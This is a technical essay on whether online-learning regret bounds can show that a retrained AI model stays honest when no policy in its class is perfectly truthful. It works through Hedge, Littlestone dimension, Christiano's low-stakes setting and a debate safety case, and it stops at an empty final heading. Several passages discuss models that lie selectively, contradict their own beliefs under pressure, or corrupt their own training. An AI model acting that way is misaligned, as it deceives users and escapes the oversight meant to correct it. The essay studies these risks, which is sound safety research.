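# Regret guarantees when no available policy is honest

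## Regret, policy classes and the low-stakes setting

A regret guarantee is a bound on how much worse a learner does, over a long run of decisions, than the best single rule in some fixed set. The idea comes from online learning, in which a system repeatedly acts, receives feedback and updates, with no separate training phase beforehand. AI safety researchers have borrowed it because it seems to offer a way to argue that an AI system will stay mostly honest if developers keep retraining it while people use it and the training signal penalises false statements. The argument usually assumes that the set of rules contains an honest one. Seeing what happens without that assumption requires fairly exact terms, and it helps to follow a single system through one long job.

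### The repeated game

Suppose an assistant answers questions, one at a time, for the staff of an engineering firm. An overseer (a person, or a system standing in for one) gives a verdict on each answer, and the developer retrains the assistant on these verdicts as the work goes on. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes online learning in nearly these terms, as answering a sequence of questions with some knowledge of the correct answers to earlier ones.

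The assistant answers $T$ questions, one per round. In round $t$ it answers question $x_t$ with its current policy $\pi_t$. A policy is a rule that turns each input into an output, so a trained model with fixed weights is one policy, and each retraining replaces one policy with another. The learner is the assistant together with its retraining procedure. After each answer, the overseer assigns a loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the answer asserts something false and 0 otherwise. The sum of the losses is the number of rounds in which the assistant asserted a falsehood, and dividing that sum by $T$ gives its dishonesty rate. For now, we assume that the overseer's verdicts are always right.

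In Shalev-Shwartz's basic protocol, the learner sees the correct answer after every round, whereas the firm's overseer marks only the answer the assistant gave. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi calls these full feedback and bandit feedback, respectively. Learning is slower with bandit feedback, but regret is defined the same way in both cases.

The policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner can end up with. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of all the policies that a neural network architecture can represent. For the assistant, $\Pi$ is one architecture with every setting of its weights that training could reach. An assistant that replies "I don't know" to everything never asserts a falsehood, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, point out that a system that makes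 no statements trivially satisfies any such standard. But the firm would not pay for that assistant, so we assume that the developer also trains for usefulness and that $\Pi$ therefore excludes policies that stay silent on most questions.

Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of a comparator, a policy that could have answered all the same questions from start to finish. Write $\hat{L}_T$ for the learner's total loss and $L_T(\pi)$ for the total loss of a fixed policy $\pi$:

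$$\hat{L}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_t(x_t)), \qquad L_T(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi(x_t)).$$

The regret over $T$ rounds is then

$$R_T = \hat{L}_T - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} L_T(\pi).$$

Suppose that the class has only two policies and that over 1,000 questions one would assert 30 falsehoods and the other 50. The learner switches between them as the verdicts come in and ends with 42 falsehoods. Its regret is 12, or 0.012 per round. Shalev-Shwartz calls regret low when $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, because the learner's average loss then approaches that of the best policy in the class.

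The firm presumably cares about the number of false answers, but online learning theory measures the learner against a comparator because it makes no statistical assumption about where the questions come from. The questions may follow no pattern, or an opponent may pick them in response to the learner's behaviour, as spammers adapt to an email filter. Nobody can bound the total loss against such an opponent, but it is often possible to bound the gap between the learner and a comparator that faced the same sequence.

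Low regret cannot always be guaranteed, even for a small policy class. Shalev-Shwartz reports an impossibility result, due to Cover, that needs only yes-or-no questions and two policies, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. An opponent who hears the learner's answer before choosing the correct one can make the learner wrong in every round. One of the two policies is right at least half the time, so the regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$ and never becomes small relative to $T$. Low regret becomes possible if the learner answers at random with chosen probabilities and the opponent must fix the correct answer before the learner's answer is drawn. This is a mild restriction for an assistant that answers factual questions, since the facts are settled before it answers.

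The comparator need not come from the class the learner draws on, so a learner can be compared with policies it could never adopt. When a regret bound mentions no comparator class, readers usually assume the two classes are the same, as they are in $R_T$ above. The formula also scores the comparator on the questions the learner actually received. That is fair if the questions would have come anyway, but much less fair if the assistant's earlier answers shaped them. Policy regret is a variant for that situation, and it scores the comparator on the inputs its own actions would have produced.

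### Realizable and agnostic

A problem is realizable if the class contains a policy that does everything right. In the running example that means a policy that asserts no falsehood on any of the questions:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} L_T(\pi) = 0.$$

The assumption that the class contains an honest policy matters a great deal, as a simple learning rule from Shalev-Shwartz's survey shows. For a finite class, the learner starts with a list of all the policies and answers each question with any policy still on it. Whenever the overseer marks an answer false, the learner removes the policy that produced it. An honest policy is never removed, so if the class contains one, the list never runs empty and the falsehoods must eventually stop, however long the series of questions. Without an honest policy, the list can run empty, leaving the rule with no policy to use, and the proof that the falsehoods stop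 no longer holds.

An agnostic guarantee makes no assumption about the minimum. It has the form

$$\hat{L}_T \le \min_{\pi \in \Pi} L_T(\pi) + r(T),$$

where $r(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, and it holds whether the best policy in the class is excellent or poor. All that the learner has to do is approach the best that the class has to offer. The regret bound is the same statement with the minimum moved to the other side.

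The agnostic view began with David Haussler, who in 1992 recast the standard theory of learning from random examples in terms of statistical decision theory, so that it no longer needed a perfect rule in the class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) named the approach in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* and asked when a computer could carry out such learning efficiently. Their learner must find, with high probability, a hypothesis whose expected loss is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best in a comparison class, which they call the touchstone class. They noted that if the truth is too complicated for the class, even the best approximation in it may make significant errors. The step from random examples to arbitrary sequences came later. *Agnostic Online learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) recounts that Littlestone had worked out which classes are learnable online, but only for the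 realizable case, where some hypothesis explains all of the data perfectly.

Realizability depends on both the policy class and the task, so the same class can be realizable for one stream of questions and far from realizable for another. For example, a class may contain a policy that never errs on unit conversions but no policy that is honest when staff ask about soil mechanics.

### The low-stakes setting

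A regret bound limits total regret over many rounds. This offers little protection if a single round can be catastrophic, so a safety argument that relies on regret also needs an assumption about the deployment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed one in 2021, called the low-stakes setting. Informally, a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain is important.

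His formal version starts from a utility $U_t(y)$: the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, at every step afterwards. The quantity $\rho$ (rho) bounds the difference in $U_t$ between any two outputs, and so measures the most that one decision can cost. The quantity $k$ is the retraining delay: by the time the system makes its decision at step $t+k$, the developer has trained it on everything up to step $t$. The goal is a total utility within

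$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of the total that an aligned model would have achieved, where the $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate the definition in the same symbols and add that reaching the goal would take a perfect training objective. Their paper, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how a developer might argue that a particular system is safe.

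In the engineering firm, $\rho$ is the harm that the worst possible answer to one question could do, and $k$ is the number of questions the assistant answers before a verdict affects its behaviour. The total harm over $T$ questions is at most $\rho T$. The goal allows a loss of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, which is a fraction $k/\sqrt{T}$ of that maximum. With a delay of 100 questions, and ignoring the constant factor, the goal allows the full maximum after 10,000 questions, so it rules nothing out. After a million questions it allows a tenth of the maximum. A developer who retrains half as often doubles $k$, and so needs four times as many questions to reach the same fraction.

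Although $\rho$ cancels out of that share, it determines how much real damage the allowed loss represents. Christiano called the setting low-stakes because the bound is only meaningful when $\rho k$, the total damage possible before retraining takes hold, is small next to everything at stake. Whether stakes are low depends mostly on how the system is deployed. If the firm has an independent engineer check every load calculation, a false answer about a beam wastes an afternoon. If the answers go straight to the building site, the same assistant with the same dishonesty rate is in a high-stakes deployment. Buhl and colleagues try to keep stakes low by having an agent work in an offline datacentre that the developers reset after each job. The low-stakes assumption also rules out a system that can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control, since retraining would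 then come too late. Christiano thought that even in a low-stakes setting, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that nobody understood.

The definition uses the aligned model as a comparator, so the goal is meaningful only if an aligned model exists. For the goal to be a guarantee about the learner's own class, that class must also contain the aligned model.

### Three meanings of honesty

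Writers on AI use the word "honest" in at least three ways, and what a dishonesty rate measures depends on which one is meant. Buhl and colleagues "define honesty as outputting correct answers". Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if, for every statement $S$, it states $S$ only when $S$ is true ($\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is\_true}(S)$), and honest if it states $S$ only when it believes $S$ ($\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$).

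Suppose that someone at the firm asks when a certain bridge opened, and that the true answer is 1932.

| The assistant's belief and reply | Correct answer? | No falsehood asserted? | Reports its belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 1934, replies 1934 | no | no | yes |
| Has no view, replies that it does not know | no | yes | yes |
| Believes 1934, replies 1932 because the user seems to expect it | yes | yes | no |
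| Believes 1932, replies 1934 | no | no | no |

The gap between giving correct answers and asserting no falsehood is narrower in the debate safety case than the table suggests, because Buhl and colleagues count a question their procedure leaves unanswered as a loss of usefulness, not of safety. The gap between asserting no falsehood and reporting one's belief is wide. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions neutrally, took a consistent reply as the model's belief, and then checked whether the model would contradict it when prompted with a motive to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while the models' tendency to stand by their beliefs fell (−0.60). The sample is small and the models date from early 2025, so these correlations may not hold generally, but they make it hard to treat accuracy and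 sincerity as one quantity.

From here on, "honest" means never asserting a falsehood, which Evans and colleagues would call "truthful". The reason for this definition is mostly practical. An overseer can compare a statement with the world, but comparing it with a model's beliefs requires some way of reading them. Where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues also worry that if training rewards a convenient falsehood and punishes only insincerity, it can produce a system that believes the falsehood and passes every check for insincerity.

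Counting every false assertion as dishonest includes good-faith mistakes, so a policy with a dishonesty rate above zero may not be deceiving anyone. Evans and colleagues would rather penalise only negligent falsehoods, the ones that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. The count also misses deception that uses only true statements, so an assistant that misleads its users only with carefully chosen truths has a dishonesty rate of zero.

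The definition of regret also applies when the assistant takes actions, such as editing files or ordering parts, and the overseer marks each one as safe or unsafe. The loss is still 0 or 1, an honest policy becomes one that never takes an unsafe action, and "I don't know" becomes declining to act or asking a person first. Buhl and colleagues treat answers and actions alike in their own scheme, where both are judged and used for retraining. Actions probably affect which inputs come next more than answers do, so the fixed sequence of questions in the regret formula is a rougher approximation for actions.

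Suppose the firm's developer has a sound proof of low regret, an overseer whose verdicts are correct, and a deployment in which no single answer can do much harm. Suppose also that every policy training can reach sometimes asserts something false. What does low regret then show about the assistant?

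## What a low-regret bound certifies

Low regret means only that the assistant's dishonesty rate will come close to that of the best policy in its class, however high that rate is. If the best policy that training can reach asserts something false on 3% of the firm's questions, an assistant with proven low regret can still answer about 3% of them falsely for as long as the firm keeps it.

### The central inequality

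Dividing both sides of the agnostic guarantee by the number of questions gives

$$\frac{\hat{L}_T}{T} \le \alpha_T + \frac{r(T)}{T}, \qquad \alpha_T = \frac{1}{T}\min_{\pi \in \Pi} L_T(\pi).$$

We still assume the overseer's verdicts are correct, so the left side is the assistant's dishonesty rate. On the right, $\alpha_T$ is the dishonesty rate of the best policy in the class on the same questions, and $r(T)/T$ is the regret per question.

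The regret per question falls towards zero as questions accumulate, but $\alpha_T$ need not. It depends on the class and the questions, so it can change if the staff start to ask easier or harder ones, but retraining does not affect it. More verdicts help the learner find the best policy in the class, but they do not add better policies to it.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization

An ideal policy would assert nothing false, so in this example $\alpha_T$ is the whole approximation error. The regret per question corresponds to the estimation error, the error that comes from finding the best policy with limited data. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part, the optimization error, because training algorithms usually stop before reaching the best fit to the data.

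Their setting is learning from $n$ random examples, where no opponent chooses the questions, but the accounting is similar. Write $E(f)$ for the expected loss of a function $f$ on a fresh example, and consider four functions. The best function of any kind is $f^*$, and the best one in the available family $\mathcal{F}$ is $f^*_{\mathcal{F}}$. The member of the family with the lowest average loss on the $n$ examples is $f_n$, and $\tilde{f}_n$ is what the training algorithm actually returns. The gap between the trained function and the ideal one then splits into

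$$\underbrace{E(f^*_{\mathcal{F}})-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde{f}_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}},$$

averaged over the random choice of examples. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three parts add up to $E(\tilde{f}_n)-E(f^*)$.

More examples reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error. Stopping training earlier raises the optimization error but saves computing time, which the developer can use to process more examples. For functions that are linear in $d$ parameters, Bottou and Bousquet bound the sum of the estimation and optimization errors by a term of order $\tau + \sqrt{d/n}$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance at which training stops and $n$ is the number of examples. If the developer never tightens the tolerance, extra data eventually stops helping. Bottou and Bousquet consider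 it unlikely that the ideal function belongs to the family, but they hold the family fixed and leave the approximation error out of their analysis because they think it involves too many practical choices about models and features. Their rates therefore describe only the errors that data and computing time can reduce.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the same accounting to neural networks. The excess loss of a trained network is at most the excess loss of any fixed comparison network in the class, plus the optimization error, plus twice the statistical error. The statistical error is the gap between average loss on the sample and true expected loss. It counts twice because it can distort the sample loss of both the trained network and the comparison network.

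A regret bound covers both estimation and optimization if it holds for the algorithm the developer runs. The two algorithms described next consult every policy in the class on every question, which is infeasible when the class contains every weight setting of a large network. Some procedures need less computation in theory. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026), the learner reaches low regret by querying whether the class can fit a given set of answers, and the number of queries depends on combinatorial measures of the class. Developers of large models instead use gradient-based training. If that training falls short of the ideal algorithm by a fixed amount per question, that amount is added to $\alpha_T$ as a second term that does not shrink.

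### One perfect policy in a million

Suppose the class contains $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ policies and the staff ask $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ questions. For simplicity, every question has a yes-or-no answer ("Does this bolt meet the specification?") and every policy must give one, so a wrong answer is a falsehood. The learner can infer the right answer from the overseer's verdict on the assistant's answer, and can then work out how every policy would have scored.

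Suppose first that one of the million policies never errs. The simple rule described earlier, which follows any policy still on the list and strikes it off when it errs, could go through 999,999 falsehoods before it reached the perfect policy. The halving algorithm does far better by making the policies vote:

1. Keep a list of all the policies that have made no error so far.
2. For each question, collect the answer of every policy on the list and give the majority's answer.
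3. After the verdict, strike off every policy that would have answered wrongly.

Whenever the assistant asserts a falsehood, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the list is removed. After $m$ falsehoods, at most $10^6/2^m$ policies remain. The perfect policy is always among them, so this number cannot fall below 1, and $m$ cannot exceed $\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$. The assistant therefore asserts at most 19 falsehoods, however large $T$ is.

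The algorithm fails if no policy is perfect. If each of the million policies erred independently on 3% of questions, the list would probably be empty after about 450 questions, with more than 999,000 questions left.

### The best policy is dishonest on 3% of questions

The remedy is to reduce a policy's influence when it errs instead of removing it. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, present a version of an algorithm that Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Most researchers now call it Hedge. It works as follows:

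1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the policies that would answer yes, and answer yes with a probability equal to their share of the total weight.
3. After the verdict, multiply the weight of every policy that would have erred by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ (eta) is a small learning rate, and leave the other weights alone.

Step 2 amounts to picking one policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and giving its answer. The randomness is necessary because of Cover's result, described earlier.

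The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight of all the policies, which starts at $N$. If the best policy asserts $k$ falsehoods, its own weight ends at $e^{-\eta k}$, so the total cannot end lower than that. But the total must fall quickly if the assistant errs often, because the assistant is likely to err exactly when much of the weight sits on policies that are wrong. If the assistant errs on question $t$ with probability $p_t$, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that the question multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}$. Writing $\hat{L}_T$ for the sum of the $p_t$, which is the expected number of falsehoods, we get

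$$e^{-\eta k} \le N e^{-\eta \hat{L}_T + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{L}_T \le k + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With a small learning rate the learner is slow to abandon bad policies, and $\ln N/\eta$ is large. With a large one it overreacts to single verdicts, and $\eta T/8$ is large. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the two costs equal, and their sum is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, T \ln N}.$$

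For a million policies and a million questions, $\eta$ is about 0.0105, so each error reduces a policy's weight by about 1%. These reductions compound, so a policy with 1,000 more errors than another ends up with about 1/37,000 of the other's weight. The regret is at most about 2,630. If the best policy is dishonest on 3% of questions, or 30,000 of them, the certificate allows up to about 32,600 dishonest answers. This limit applies to the expected number, because the assistant's answers are random. If the questions do not depend on the assistant's random draws, the actual total has a standard deviation of less than 180.

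The next table applies the same formula to shorter and longer runs, with $\eta$ reset for each length and the best policy always at 3%.

| Questions | Best policy's falsehoods | Limit on regret | Falsehoods allowed | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 263 | 563 | 5.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 2,628 | 32,628 | 3.26% |
| 100,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 26,283 | 3,026,283 | 3.03% |

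As the number of questions grows, the share of answers that the bound allows to be false approaches 3%, but the number of falsehoods it allows keeps growing. At a million questions, the best policy's own falsehoods make up 92% of the number allowed.

A better analysis helps only with the small part. If the developer knows in advance that the best policy will err at most $k$ times, Ben-David and colleagues show that another choice of $\eta$ limits the expected falsehoods to

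$$k + \sqrt{2k \ln N} + \ln N.$$

With $k = 30{,}000$ the regret drops from about 2,630 to about 920, and the total allowance from about 32,600 to 30,900. With $k = 0$ the formula gives about 14, close to what halving achieves. The developer also has to get the 3% from another source, because the theorem holds for every value of $k$ and doesn't determine which one applies.

### Littlestone dimension and the general rates

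The number of policies is a crude measure of how hard a class is to learn. Suppose the firm stocks a million different components, exactly one is defective, and each of the million policies flags a different component. Halving guarantees at most 19 errors. But a learner that declares every component sound until it is wrong makes at most one error, because that error identifies the defective component.

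Nick Littlestone found the exact measure in 1988. It uses trees with a question at each branching point and one branch each for "no" and "yes". The class shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some policy in the class gives the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension $d$ is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. In the component example, $d$ is 1 because a tree of depth 2 would need a policy that flags two components.

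An opponent can use such a tree to force $d$ errors on any learner whose answers are predictable. He asks the question at the top, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the branch for the other answer and repeats. After $d$ questions the learner has erred $d$ times, but some policy in the class has answered every question correctly, so the problem is still realizable. Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never errs more than $d$ times. It works like halving, but instead of the answer with the most supporters, it gives the answer whose supporters form the subclass with the larger dimension. Each error then lowers the dimension of the remaining list by at least one. Since $d$ is never more than $\log_2 N$, the algorithm is at least as good as halving in the worst case. Some infinite classes also have a small $d$, so the algorithm makes few errors on them too.

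Ben-David and colleagues showed that the same number, $d$, also bounds the regret in the agnostic case. Hedge cannot keep a weight for each policy in an infinite class, so they replaced the policies with a finite set of stand-ins. Each one runs Littlestone's algorithm but reverses its answer on a chosen set of at most $d$ rounds. For any sequence of $T$ questions, every policy in the class gives the same answers as one of the stand-ins. There are at most about $T^d$ stand-ins, so Hedge's regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, d\, T \ln T}$. They also proved that an opponent can force a regret of at least $\sqrt{dT/8}$ by repeating each question on a path down the tree $T/d$ times and choosing the right answers by coin flips.

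The two results differed by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed this factor by proving that the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) extends this rate to questions with any number of possible answers, even infinitely many, so the setting is closer to that of an assistant that replies in free text. When a model builds each answer in $M$ successive steps, the regret rises by a factor of at most order $\sqrt{\log M}$, according to *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Long answers therefore add little to the estimation error, though they may still affect the approximation error.

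How fast the regret per question falls depends on whether the class contains a perfect policy. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, proved that the optimal number of expected errors is

$$k + \Theta\left(\sqrt{kd} + d\right),$$

where $k$ is again the number of errors of the best policy and $\Theta$ means "of this order, up to constant factors". If $k$ is zero, the regret stays of order $d$ forever, and the regret per question falls like $1/T$. If $k$ is a fixed share of the questions, the regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and the regret per question falls only like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bottou and Bousquet report the same contrast for random examples, where the error falls roughly like $1/n$ in the realizable case and like $1/\sqrt{n}$ under the simplest general bound.

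The difference is large in practice. To push the regret per question below 0.01% with a million policies, halving needs 190,000 questions if one policy is perfect. If the best policy errs on 3% of questions, Hedge needs about 690 million by the simple bound, or about 83 million by the sharper one. An approximation error thus adds a constant to the dishonesty rate and also slows convergence to that constant. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the learner's error rate in ordinary online learning at least converges to the rate at which the data depart from the class, and they show that this can fail for learning through debate.

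The certificate also depends on whether the best policy's 3% loss comes from actual falsehoods or from wrong verdicts. Ben-David and colleagues treat a case in which the class contains a policy that is always right, but each verdict is wrong independently with probability at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 3%, the expected number of actual falsehoods over the whole run is at most about 21. If the policies are at fault instead, the same 3% loss could mean a certificate for 32,600 falsehoods.

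### What the certificate leaves open

Even the larger allowance might be acceptable if the firm knew what the 32,600 falsehoods looked like. But the regret bound limits only the sum of the losses, not their pattern.

A low-regret bound does not restrict which rounds go wrong. If the best policy happens to be honest on the first 970,000 questions and wrong on all of the last 30,000, the assistant can also be wrong on all of those and still satisfy the bound. A good record over the first 97% of the run would then be no evidence about the rest. The realizable case has a milder version of this problem, since halving makes at most 19 errors but the nineteenth can come arbitrarily late.

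The errors may also be correlated. Suppose that 3% of the questions concern bolts from a single supplier, and compare a policy that answers all of those falsely with a policy whose errors fall at random. Both have a dishonesty rate of 3%, so they get the same certificate. But staff who check the assistant's answers against one another would probably notice scattered errors, whereas thousands of false answers that agree would seem to confirm one another. The proof also doesn't require the errors to be accidental. A policy that lies exactly when a lie would serve some purpose has the same loss as a careless policy that errs equally often.

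Severity is the easiest of these gaps to narrow. The overseer can score each falsehood between 0 and 1 by the harm it does, and Hedge's regret bound still holds, with total harm in place of the number of falsehoods. The comparator becomes the policy that does the least total harm, which may not be the one that tells the fewest falsehoods. But on this scale, if a collapsed bridge scores 1 and a wasted afternoon scores 0.00001, a regret limit of 2,630 allows 2,630 collapses, even when the best policy causes none.

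The approximation error also makes the low-stakes assumption harder to satisfy. Christiano's goal allowed a total loss of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, where $k$ is the retraining delay, not the number of errors. With a delay of one question and a constant factor of 1, that is the harm of 1,000 worst-case answers in a million. If every false answer did the maximum harm, the certificate in our example would allow more than thirty times as much, and the ratio would grow with longer runs because $0.03\,T$ grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Meeting the goal at a million questions would require the best policy to have a dishonesty rate below 0.1%, and this limit falls as $T$ grows.

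### Acting outside the class

The inequality is an upper limit, and a learner can sometimes do better than every policy in the class it competes with. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always acts on some policy from the class, possibly one drawn at random, and improper if it may act in other ways. Hedge, as described above, is proper. Halving is improper, because the majority's answers may not match any single policy's.

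Improper learning helps even when the class contains a perfect policy. In the component example, a proper learner always has to flag a component. An opponent who can predict which one it will flag can ask about that component each time, forcing up to 999,999 errors. If the learner instead picks at random among the policies that still fit the evidence, an opponent who asks about the sound components one by one still causes about 13 errors on average. The improper learner that declares everything sound makes a single error. Filmus and colleagues note that proper learners, even randomized ones, are inherently suboptimal in this kind of problem.

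When no policy is perfect, an improper learner may make fewer errors than the best policy in the class. For example, it could answer a million questions by majority vote of three policies, each dishonest on 3% of them. If no two policies err on the same question, the vote is always right and the regret is minus 30,000. If their errors are statistically independent, at least two err on about 0.26% of questions, and the vote asserts about 2,650 falsehoods. If all three err on the same 30,000 questions, voting gains nothing. Policies that share an architecture and an overseer probably share many of their errors, so a developer could not count on the favourable cases without measuring the overlap.

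The regret theorem does not guarantee this gain, and no refinement of it could without a further assumption. The optimal error count that Filmus and colleagues derived also applies to improper learners, and it is never less than $k$. For any method of combining the policies, an opponent can find a sequence of questions on which the best policy errs at most $k$ times and the learner errs at least $k$ times in expectation. An engineering firm's questions are unlikely to be this unfavorable, but a proof that a vote will beat the best policy has to assume some limit on how often the policies are wrong together.

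## Safety arguments that assume an honest comparator

Two published arguments for keeping an AI system honest through retraining compare the system with a policy that does nothing wrong, or almost nothing. Both depend on the assumption that training could find such a policy. Christiano makes this assumption about a single model in his argument for the low-stakes setting. In their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues make it about two models that argue against each other.

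### Christiano's derivation

Christiano wanted to show that if stakes are low, a developer who has found a good training objective has solved most of the problem. He first supposed that the developer could compute the utilities $U_t(y)$ in the low-stakes goal exactly. Let $M_t$ be the trained model at step $t$ and $y_t$ its output. Let $M^*_t$ be an aligned model that is competitive with (roughly as capable as) $M_t$, and let $y^*_t$ be its output in the same situation.

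A system that was aligned at every step would obtain $U_1(y^*_1)$, and the trained system actually obtains $U_T(y_T)$. Because $U_t$ already assumes aligned behaviour after step $t$, the value of the actual output at one step equals the value of an aligned output at the next, so $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. When we add up the differences between aligned and actual outputs, the intermediate terms cancel:

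$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\right].$$

Suppose the engineering firm's project is worth 100 units with an aligned assistant, and the second of three answers is a falsehood that will eventually reduce its value by 4 units. The differences are 0, 4 and 0, and the total loss is 4. The whole loss is counted at the step that caused it, even if the firm only discovers the faulty beam months later. So the sum stays exact even when an answer changes which questions come next.

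Nobody can compute these utilities in practice, since some decisions depend on facts that become known only years later. Christiano therefore settled for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what the overseer can know at the time.

The remaining task is to keep the sum small, which is an ordinary online learning problem. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the latest loss. Christiano notes that if the loss is convex and the aligned model is fixed, SGD has a regret of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, as the low-stakes goal requires. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so SGD cannot get stuck in a local minimum higher than the global one.

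The standard proof is short, and it shows where the aligned model enters. Let $w_t$ be the weights at step $t$, $w^*$ the weights of any comparator, $g_t$ the gradient of the loss $f_t$, and $\eta$ the step size. With no retraining delay, each update changes the squared distance to the comparator as follows:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

For a convex loss, $g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)$ is at least as large as the gap $f_t(w_t)-f_t(w^*)$. Whenever the learner does much worse than the comparator, the update therefore moves it closer to the comparator. This cannot go on indefinitely, because a distance cannot fall below zero. If the comparator starts at distance $D$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, summing over all the steps gives

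$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(w_t)-f_t(w^*)\right] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2 T}{2} = DG\sqrt{T} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}.$$

The inequality holds for any comparator $w^*$, aligned or not, so it becomes a safety argument only if some setting of the weights gives an aligned model. The bound also grows with $D$, so it is weaker for a more distant comparator.

The proof also needs a fixed comparator, but $M^*_t$ changes as the trained model improves. Christiano thought similar methods would work with a moving comparator. The developer could instead compare every step with the most competent aligned model available at the end of training, though he expected that to be harder.

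### The best learnable model

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof does not apply to the systems Christiano had in mind. He argued that this matters less than it seems, because if SGD cannot find the optimum, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and the argument needs only a regret bound against the "best learnable model". He called the case for such a bound heuristic but apparently valid, and he knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted it.

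Suppose that the best learnable model is not aligned, and call its output $y^\circ_t$. Each term of the sum then splits in two:

$$U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t) = \left[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y^\circ_t)\right] + \left[U_t(y^\circ_t)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$

The regret bound limits the sum of the second brackets. The first bracket is the shortfall of the best learnable model. If that model does worse than the aligned one on a share $\alpha$ of the steps, by at most $\rho$ each time, the total loss is at most of order

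$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\alpha T.$$

With a retraining delay of 100 questions, a shortfall on 1% of questions and a constant factor of 1, the bound after a million questions is 11% of the greatest possible harm. Regret contributes 10 percentage points and the shortfall contributes 1. After 100 million questions, each contributes 1 point. The bound then keeps falling towards 1% but never goes below it.

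Christiano answers that any satisfactory alignment scheme already has to explain why the aligned model $M^*$ is not much harder to find than the unaligned model $M$, and that the regret bound needs basically the same explanation. This is a fair account of the argument's structure, but it means that the regret bound adds no evidence that training can find an aligned model. If dishonest policies are easier to learn than honest ones, the claim that SGD's limits hurt both equally also fails.

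Christiano acknowledged this in an online discussion of a related proposal, in which a model solves hard tasks by handing easier ones to copies of itself. When a participant pointed out that regret bounds compare a learner only with policies in its own class, while people care about how it does against the truth, Christiano agreed that he would have to argue that some policy in the class performs well. He hoped to do so partly by testing models in advance on tasks that do not get harder as models improve. For the remaining tasks, he would argue that a system able to do something impactful in the world should also be able to take the steps needed to do it safely.

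The participant also noted that if a learner has made 1,000 fewer errors than its bound allows, it could fail on the next 1,000 tasks and still satisfy the bound. Christiano accepted this but said that 1,001 attempts would then guarantee one success, probably at a tiny fraction of the total training cost. A shortfall means the developer needs more attempts. If the best learnable model errs on 1% of a million tasks, the bound allows another 10,000 errors, so guaranteeing one success takes 11,001 attempts.

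### Kosoy's objection

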